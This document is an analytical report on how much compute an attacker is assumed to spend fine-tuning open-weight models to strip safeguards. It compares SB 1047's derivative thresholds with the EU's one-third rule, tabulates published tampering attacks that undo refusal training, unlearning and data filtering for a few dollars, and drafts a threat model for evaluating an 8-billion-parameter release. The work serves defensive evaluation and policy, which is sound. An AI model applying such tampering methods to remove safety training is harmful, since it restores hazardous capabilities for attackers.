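OpenAI chose its assumed attacker's compute budget itself. A California bill, SB 1047, would have set a much larger budget in law, making the original developer of a very large model answerable for copies modified with up to 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Under a rule the European Commission has since issued for a different purpose, anyone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute becomes the provider of the modified model.

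### Derivatives under SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Under the bill, someone who fine-tunes a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, creates a new covered model and takes on a developer's duties. A copy fine-tuned with less compute is a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extend to it. Unmodified copies, copies changed without fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software are also derivatives.

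The clause on fine-tuned derivatives is badly drafted. It describes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, it excludes a copy fine-tuned for $12. At the speed and price assumed in the first section, $10 million buys about 5.3 × 10^24 operations, so only fine-tuning between that amount and 3 × 10^25 would count. The legislature can hardly have meant this, since the law counts an unmodified copy as a derivative even though it costs nothing to make. The dollar figure may instead describe the 3 × 10^25 limit. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, lists fine-tuned covered models among the derivatives without mentioning a minimum cost, and the rest of this section follows that reading.

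### What the developer would have owed

The duties concern "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol with tests for whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of such harm. The protocol would also have had to explain how the tests assess "post-training modifications". The bill defines these to include removing safeguards and sets no minimum cost, so the testing duty would have covered cheap tampering even if "derivative" is read literally.

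Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

Some of the bill's duties, such as being able to shut down copies of the model and reporting safety incidents, applied only to copies that the developer controlled. The bill didn't require an open-weight developer to shut down strangers' copies, which it can't do. But the duty of care before release had no such limit, so the developer would have had to consider what strangers might do with the weights.

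Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), whose full text is in AGORA, the Attorney General could seek a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeated violation. For a model just above the 10^26 limit, these maximums are about $19 million and $57 million at the price assumed here.

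### Why this is an attacker budget

SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would have determined which modifications counted against a model's developer, much as the budget in an evaluation determines which attacks count against the safeguard. If an attacker fine-tuned a covered model with 10^20 operations and used it to cause a disaster, the copy would have been a derivative, and the Attorney General could have asked whether the original developer took reasonable care to prevent this. If the attacker used 4 × 10^25 operations, the copy would have been a new covered model and the attacker would have been its developer.

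At the price assumed here, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $57 million, compared with the $1 million or more that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, and amount to 2.5 million times the compute of the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*. But the bill would have required reasonable care against unreasonable risk, not a safeguard that could withstand that much fine-tuning. A developer could have argued that hardly anyone with $57 million would spend it this way, or that the modified model would not be dangerous enough to cause critical harm. A test like OpenAI's of gpt-oss would have been useful evidence for the second argument.

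The bill's definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so a developer could have defended a release partly by arguing that the information was already public.

### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by the cost and amount of computation. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for imposing strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but wanted them based on empirical evidence.

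The message doesn't mention derivatives or the fine-tuning threshold, but its argument about smaller models applies to the open-weight models in the earlier sections. The GPU-hours that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b suggest that training it took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about a thirtieth of the bill's limit. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used to test TAR took less. SB 1047 would have covered neither model, so their developers would have had no duties under it for any modified copy.

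### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

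Modifiers often don't know the original figure. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines replace it with one of two thresholds from elsewhere in the rules:

- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOPs, or 3.3 × 10^24. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs belongs in this class.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22. The Commission uses 10^23 as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

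A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and its training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified model has it too, and the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the original provider's later training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

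The Commission knew that few modifications would pass the threshold and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

The threshold changed while the Commission was drafting the guidelines. In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed fixed limits of about 3 × 10^21 FLOPs for ordinary general-purpose models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* confirms that these limits would have applied to those who modify another provider's model. California had moved in the opposite direction, from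 a relative limit to a fixed one. Blogger thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* quotes an earlier draft of SB 1047 in which a model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning exceeded 25 per cent of the original training compute.

The European Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule since July 2025. In May 2026, the publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no later version. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the summary of the changes in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) doesn't mention the rule. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these seem to be mistakes, since the Commission's page lists 18 July 2025.

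### The same two models under each threshold

The table shows how much fine-tuning would move responsibility to the modifier for two models, one trained with 10^24 FLOPs and the other with 10^26 or slightly more, enough for SB 1047 to have covered it.

| Rule | Model trained with 10^24 FLOPs | Model trained with 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Not covered | 3 × 10^25 ($57 million) |
| EU, original compute known | 3.3 × 10^23 ($630,000) | 3.3 × 10^25 ($63 million) |
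| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 ($63,000) | 3.3 × 10^24 ($6.3 million) |
| EU draft of April 2025 | 3 × 10^21 ($5,700) | 3 × 10^24 ($5.7 million) |

For the larger model, the Californian and European thresholds are nearly equal, because SB 1047's 3 × 10^25 FLOPs is 30 per cent of the original 10^26, close to the EU's one third. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOPs, SB 1047's threshold would stay at 3 × 10^25, or 3 per cent of the original compute, while the EU's would rise to 3.3 × 10^26, eleven times as high.

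If SB 1047 had covered the smaller model, its threshold would have been 30 times the model's training compute, and the original developer would have remained responsible for modifications that used far more compute than the original training. The bill avoided this by covering only very large models, and it would have let a state agency update both compute thresholds each year from 2027. According to Inside Global Tech, the agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, apart from the adjustment for inflation.

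In both examples, a modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute reaches the EU threshold with a tenth of the fine-tuning compute that would otherwise be needed. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make modifiers responsible after less fine-tuning, unless they can estimate the original compute.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so the same modification could exceed a fixed limit on a large model but not on a small one. With full fine-tuning, the modifier exceeds the one-third threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size.

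The threshold does depend on how long the original developer trained. Suppose two models each have 8 billion parameters, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. Fine-tuning on 2 trillion tokens makes the modifier a provider in the first case but not in the second. That may be sensible if extra data changes a heavily trained model less, but the Commission's argument about size doesn't establish that it does.

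A fixed threshold makes more sense as an attacker budget, because the money a criminal group can spend doesn't grow when the developer uses a larger cluster. A relative threshold better fits the Commission's question, which is whether the modified model is different enough to need its own provider.

### Responsibility without a resistance standard

Both rules determine who is responsible for a modified model, but neither specifies how much tampering a safeguard must survive. A model that loses its refusals after ten fine-tuning steps could satisfy SB 1047 if it has no dangerous capabilities, while a safeguard that resists 10^20 FLOPs might be inadequate for a model that can help design a weapon.

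SB 1047 would have left the courts to decide what reasonable care means. One factor would have been how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Casper and colleagues found that almost no open-weight developers report tampering tests, so a developer might have compared well with little tampering testing.

The Commission comes closest to describing an attacker budget in its reasons for the one-third rule. It says the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above that threshold will change the risk. This could imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which would include every tampering attack in the earlier sections with a known compute figure. But the guidelines don't draw that conclusion or tell providers to test for those effects.

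As of late 2026, EU law requires adversarial testing of systemic-risk models, including open-source ones, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't specify that the tests must include modified weights. California has SB 53, which *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes as a transparency act.

### Cheap modifications

SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for cheap modifications of its model and excluded only expensive ones. The objection that a threshold in the millions of dollars misses the modifications that matter most, because an attacker can remove refusal training for a few dollars, is therefore largely mistaken. Newsom's complaint about smaller models is harder to answer, because the bill did not cover any modification of a model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

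The objection is stronger against the EU rule. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result will almost never use as much as a third of the model's original training compute. The underlying test, whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk, could still cover such a case because the compute criterion is only indicative. Under the FAQ's narrower reading, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold.

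The Commission replies that most people who fine-tune a model are ordinary developers, and that a low threshold would burden them with a provider's duties for harmless work. The original provider of a systemic-risk model also has to keep assessing and reducing its risks after release. But when the weights are open, the provider can do little about a copy that someone else has already changed. Classifying the modifier as a provider wouldn't help much against criminals either, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to comply with duties such as filing technical documentation.

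### Checking the compute

Regulators can't tell from a model's weights how much fine-tuning it has had, so they depend on reports from the modifier, who may want to stay below the threshold. Honest estimates can also differ. SB 1047 has no rule on whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning. The bill relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of cost. In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission because of its compute must report the FLOPs to two significant figures and describe how it estimated them.

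The AI Office called training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities but the best available measure for legal certainty. It thought benchmarks were still too immature to be reliable criteria and that companies needed something they could check easily. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, but they can't test the finished model until afterward.

Fine-tuning runs near the thresholds for the largest models are at least hard to hide from the hardware supplier. At the speed assumed here, 3 × 10^25 FLOPs would occupy 10,000 H100s for about 87 days. SB 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model and to assess whether they intended to train one. But the bill defined such a cluster as capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, about ten times the capacity of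 those H100s. A modifier could therefore have reached the fine-tuning threshold within three months on a rented cluster of 10,000 H100s without triggering the check.

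## The cases on one scale, and what compute leaves out

The two legal rules use FLOPs, but the evaluations in earlier sections measure budgets in steps, examples, trials or dollars. Casper and colleagues list this mix of measures among the problems that existing test frameworks haven't fully solved. The table puts twelve evaluations on one scale, from most to least compute where the compute is known. Each row gives the evaluation's largest run, except the row for Hossain, which covers all 40 trials of one attack on an 8-billion-parameter model.

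| Evaluation | Parameters | Steps | Tokens | FLOPs | Share of pretraining | Price | Search counted? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtered data | 6.9 billion | 10,000 | 305 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.055% | $24 | No | Accuracy stayed low |
| Qi and colleagues, TAR | 8 billion | 1,000 | 52 million | 2.5 × 10^18 | 0.0003% | $4.80 | No | Most of the accuracy recovered |
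| Hossain and colleagues, 21 models | 8 billion | 16 to 1,024 per trial | 43 million | 2.0 × 10^18 | 0.0003% | $3.90 | Yes | Every model became harmful |
| Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR | 8 billion | 500 | 26 million | 1.3 × 10^18 | 0.0002% | $2.40 | No | Average accuracy half the undefended model's |
| Zloczower and colleagues, six defences | 7 to 8 billion | 3,375 | 14 million at most | 4.4 × 10^17 at most | 0.00006% | $0.84 at most | No | Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, slightly in some |
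| Shilov and colleagues, strict filter | 0.25 billion | 350 | 184 million | 2.8 × 10^17 | 3.6% | $0.50 | Unknown | Biology relearned |
| Original test of Representation Noising | 7 billion | 2,500 | 2 million | 9.0 × 10^16 | 0.0001% | $0.17 | No | Refusals mostly survived |
| Che and colleagues, unlearning | 8 billion | 50 at most | 0.2 million | about 10^16 | 0.000001% | $0.02 | No | Most methods undone |
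| Rosati and colleagues, filtered data | 6.9 billion | 126 | 0.15 million | 6.3 × 10^15 | 0.00003% | $0.01 | No | Accuracy passed 60 per cent |
| Lee and colleagues, Korean | 0.1 billion | 500 | 8 million | 4.9 × 10^15 | 0.4% | $0.01 | No | Distilled models relearned more slowly |
| Rathi and Radford, token removal | 1.8 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Medical loss recovered |
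| OpenAI, gpt-oss | 117 billion, 5.1 billion active | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; assumed attacker has $1 million or more | Unknown | Below the High threshold |

Some of these figures are rough. The rows for Hossain and Rosati assume 200 tokens per example. The shares for the 8-billion-parameter models are based on the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3, and the share for Representation Noising is based on Llama 2's 2 trillion.

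The prices assume, as before, that an H100 costs $2.74 an hour and reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed. The pretraining runs of O'Brien and colleagues support the assumed speed. Each run took 2.26 × 10^22 FLOPs by the 6N formula and used 15,632 processor-hours, which gives 4.0 × 10^14 FLOPs per second per processor, the rate assumed here. An attacker with one rented processor may not do as well as a laboratory with 128.

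### What the table shows

Running all ten attacks with a known price would cost less than $40. The next budget in the table is the $1 million or more that OpenAI assumes its attacker has. That is about 40,000 times the price of the largest attack with a compute figure. None of these evaluations reports what an attacker could do with $1,000 or $100,000.

The ranking by steps differs from the ranking by FLOPs in several places. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues ranks second in steps but fifth in compute. The original test of Representation Noising ran for 2,500 steps on a model almost 30 times as large as the one Shilov and colleagues attacked for 350 steps, yet it used a third of the compute because its batches were small and its texts were short. Of the two attacks with exactly 500 steps, the one on TAR used over 250 times the compute of the one on the Korean model. The 40 trials by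 Hossain and colleagues total about 13,300 steps, more than the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, but used a sixth of the compute.

Ranking by share of pretraining compute changes the order again. The attack on the Korean model is last in FLOPs and second in share.

The table doesn't rank the safeguards, because the outcomes are on different scales and some rows give a fixed budget while others give the compute needed to reach a target. One filtered model withstood a $24 attack, but a one-cent attack using different data then passed its target. A higher compute figure means the testers searched further, which is useful to know, but they may still have missed a more effective attack.

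### Whether data is a bottleneck

Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to thousands of steps is much of a barrier, because such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open how much the need for training data would hinder an attacker.

The estimate of tens of dollars fits the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but the estimate of minutes is too low. A run would take about half an hour even if the attacker gave each of the 16 examples in a batch its own H100. The 3,375 steps used by Zloczower and colleagues take only minutes.

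How hard it is to get data depends on the safeguard. The data needed to undo refusal training is easy to get. Zloczower and colleagues took their harmful examples from a public dataset, and Qi and colleagues used a hundred harmless examples to restore much of one defended model's compliance with harmful requests.

Getting the data may be a real obstacle for an attacker who wants to teach a model knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues used papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, but experts had to select them, and WMDP's developers give the collection only to users who register for it. If an attacker without access had to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a substitute, as O'Brien and colleagues suspect, the data would cost hundreds of times as much as the training.

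Nobody has tested this directly. An evaluator could give one team the finished collection and another team only a sum of money, then compare how far each gets with the same amount of compute.

Part of the cost of data is itself compute, which an evaluator can count. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures resistance as a hitting time, the first update at which the attacker's expected loss falls to a chosen level. It counts updates only after preprocessing, and notes that a guarantee about compute would have to state the cost of any preprocessing separately. That cost can be larger than the training. In building their filter, O'Brien and colleagues spent 1.33 × 10^20 FLOPs on having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write synthetic text, eleven times the compute of their attack. An attacker who generated training data on that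 scale would have a total budget of

data generation + all training runs + testing,

and a count of the final training run would miss more than nine tenths of it.

### Skill and search

A FLOP count leaves out the attacker's skill. Attacks on TAR with equal compute had very different results, partly because skilled researchers worked out why one attack was failing.

If an engineer costs $100 an hour, half a day of work costs ten times as much as all the priced attacks in the table together. For a cheap attack, the hours people spend may therefore be a better measure of difficulty than the compute. Casper and colleagues list "effort" among the alternatives to compute, but none of the evaluations in the table reports working hours. Skill is a weak long-term barrier, since one expert can publish a program that beginners then run.

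Search is easier to include, because failed runs use compute like any others. Only one row of the table clearly counts it. An attacker who searches also has to test the results, which uses more compute. Zloczower and colleagues ran 96 attacks in their full experiment, which included some extra undefended models, and tested 2,016 checkpoints with 1,000 written answers at each. If every model had 8 billion parameters and every answer reached the limit of 512 tokens, generating the answers would cost about $250 at the slow generation speed assumed earlier, compared with about $80 for the training. Most attackers would test far less, but a budget that leaves out testing can be much too low.

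### Budgets that go out of date

Compute has become much cheaper over the long run, despite the recent rise in rental prices. If the price halved every two years, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $30 in ten years, and the weights would still be available.

Better algorithms and data also reduce the number of FLOPs an attack needs, so stating the budget in FLOPs only partly solves the problem. The largest such reduction so far may be for the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. Within six months, an attack succeeded with one two-thousandth of the compute used in the original test, though on an easier target.

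A ceiling on training compute also doesn't cover forms of tampering that need almost no training.

### The case for FLOPs

A FLOP budget is therefore incomplete, but the alternatives share most of its gaps. Like a FLOP budget, a step count leaves out data, skill and search, and it also leaves out batch size, text length and model size. Token counts are better, but Zloczower and colleagues warn that they aren't a common budget for models of different sizes. They attacked models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, and the larger one needs more than four times as much compute per token.

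Counting in FLOPs also lets evaluators add up the different parts of one attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes this argument for attacks through prompts, where one step may involve running the target model, computing gradients through it, generating a new prompt with a second model and grading the answer with a third. Converting queries and gradient steps to FLOPs gives them a common unit. The same applies to a tampering attack that combines generated data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts at a task.

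*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a way to release a model so that it is harder to fine-tune, and claims that an attacker needs at least 6.4 times as many FLOPs to reach the same quality as with the ordinary model. The 6.4 is a factor of 4.8 multiplied by 4/3. The 4/3 comes from the locked model having to recompute intermediate results at the batch size tested, which takes 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6. The attacker also needs at least 6.4 times as much time only if the ordinary model uses the hardware at least as efficiently as the locked one.

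A factor of 6.4 is a precise claim that others can test. It would raise the cost of the first section's $12 attack to $77. The factor depends on the attacks tried, which used four learning rates, so a better attack could lower it.

The last advantage of FLOPs is that pretraining sets an upper limit on a worthwhile attack, even when the attack's own compute is unknown. Rathi and Radford published no absolute figure for restoring medical knowledge to their 1.8-billion-parameter model, but pretraining it costs about $750, so an attacker has no reason to spend more than that. Steps have no such limit, because an attacker can always use smaller batches and take more steps.

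### Who the budget should represent

In a 2024 online exchange, a commenter criticised Representation Noising, one of the first defences against harmful fine-tuning, on grounds that apply to most of the table. The commenter called one pass through 10,000 examples a tiny budget compared with pretraining, and argued that developers should plan for an open-source community that wants to unlock models to spend at least $1 million. They should plan for China or a large terrorist group to spend 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of training the model from scratch, and the commenter saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much.

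One of the defence's developers agreed that the test attacks had been very small and that groups able to train their own model would be unaffected, but thought it worth making tampering more expensive for everyone else. This could matter most for future models that cost billions to train, if governments could detect anyone training such a model from scratch. If a safeguard forced an attacker to spend nearly as much, governments could detect the attacker too.

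The commenter's $1 million is about six million times the 17 cents the test cost. Whether $1 million is a sensible budget depends on the model, as the next table shows. The $10,000 limit for a skilled individual comes from the RAND scale mentioned earlier, and the $1 million comes from the exchange and from OpenAI. The amounts for the hobbyist and the state are only illustrations.

| Attacker | Money | FLOPs | Compared with pretraining Llama 3 8B | Compared with a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs |
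|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $100 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 0.007% | 0.00005% |
| Skilled individual | $10,000 | 5.3 × 10^21 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| Funded group | $1 million | 5.3 × 10^23 | 73% | 0.5% |
| State | $100 million | 5.3 × 10^25 | 73 times as much | 53% |

For a small model, the commenter's two budgets are in the wrong order. One to ten per cent of Llama 3 8B's pretraining compute costs $14,000 to $137,000, much less than the $1 million budget for the open-source community. The whole range exceeds $1 million only when pretraining costs more than $100 million. A developer should therefore first name an attacker and an amount of money, then work out what share of pretraining compute that is.

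The table also suggests which attackers are worth planning for. A group with $1 million could almost afford to train Llama 3 8B from scratch, so safeguards in a model of that size can do little to stop it. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOPs, the same group is the most relevant attacker, because it can afford extensive fine-tuning but could never afford to train the model. A state could probably train a comparable model in either case, or might use one it already has.

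Hobbyists are harder to place on the scale. Ten thousand people with $100 each have $1 million between them, but they can't easily combine it into one large training run. They can instead make many small attempts, and only one person has to succeed and publish the result. An evaluator should therefore allow this group a low budget per run and a very large number of runs.

Some filters have reached the commenter's range of 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, but only on tiny models. In Shilov and colleagues' test, a model that costs about $15 to pretrain relearned biology with 3.6 per cent of its pretraining compute. No published test shows a safeguard on a $1 million model withstanding an attack that uses 1 per cent of pretraining compute.

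### A threat model for an 8-billion-parameter release

Suppose a developer plans to release an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens using about $1.4 million of compute. The developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and wants to claim that the filter resists tampering. It might publish the following statement.

1. Goal: the attacker wants a model that scores above 35 per cent on biosecurity questions in cloze format. Guessing scores 25 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similar model without the filter, scores 46.
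2. Access: the attacker has all the weights, and knows how the filter works and what it removed.
3. Compute: the attacker can use 10^22 FLOPs in total, which cost $19,000 today and equal 1.4 per cent of pretraining. This is about twice what a skilled individual can buy with $10,000, so the ceiling will still cover that person if the price of compute halves.
4. Data: the attacker has the WMDP paper collection, a set of practice questions, ordinary public text and anything a model can generate within the ceiling. The people who wrote the practice questions did not write the test questions.
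5. Search: every failed run, test and generated example counts towards the ceiling. Within it, the attacker can make any number of attempts.
6. Utility constraint: the attacked model must keep 90 per cent of the general capability of a comparable undefended model, on tests that include written answers.
7. Undefended comparison: the testers make the same attacks, with the same search, on a model without the filter.
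8. Cost curve: the developer publishes the best score found, and that model's capability, at every threefold increase in total spending from 10^16 FLOPs to the ceiling. It also gives the compute of each winning run alone.
9. Exclusions: the claim doesn't cover hazardous documents placed in the prompt, tampering without training, or attackers with more than 10^22 FLOPs.

The ceiling of 10^22 FLOPs is over 800 times the compute of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but less than 2 per cent of the compute the developer used for pretraining. It is enough for a serious search. Forty trials of 10^19 FLOPs for each of eight kinds of attack use 3.2 × 10^21. Repeating the most successful attack with five seeds, at 10^21 FLOPs each, uses another 5 × 10^21. The remaining 1.8 × 10^21 is available for generating data and testing.

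Testers would run out of new data long before they ran out of compute. A run of 10^21 FLOPs processes about 21 billion tokens, enough for nearly 140 passes through the WMDP papers. Most of those passes would teach the model little, so if the testers had nothing else to train on, a good result at the compute ceiling would be much weaker evidence that the safeguard resists tampering. The developer should publish the number of distinct training examples alongside the compute used.

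The most awkward part is getting an undefended model to compare against. A developer who adds refusal training or unlearning to a finished model can attack the earlier version. A developer who filters the pretraining data would have to spend another $1.4 million to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data. It would be cheaper to attack a similar public model instead, and to train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, to check that the difference in resistance comes from the filter.

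The utility constraint measures capability against an undefended model because Hossain and colleagues measured it against the defended one, which let a badly damaged model pass. With the undefended baseline, a filter that ruined the model would make every attack fail the constraint, so the developer also has to publish the released model's own capability.

If the score is still rising at 10^22 FLOPs, the developer should report the slope at that point. An attacker with $40,000 could use twice as much compute, and readers need to know whether that would be enough to push the score past 35 per cent.
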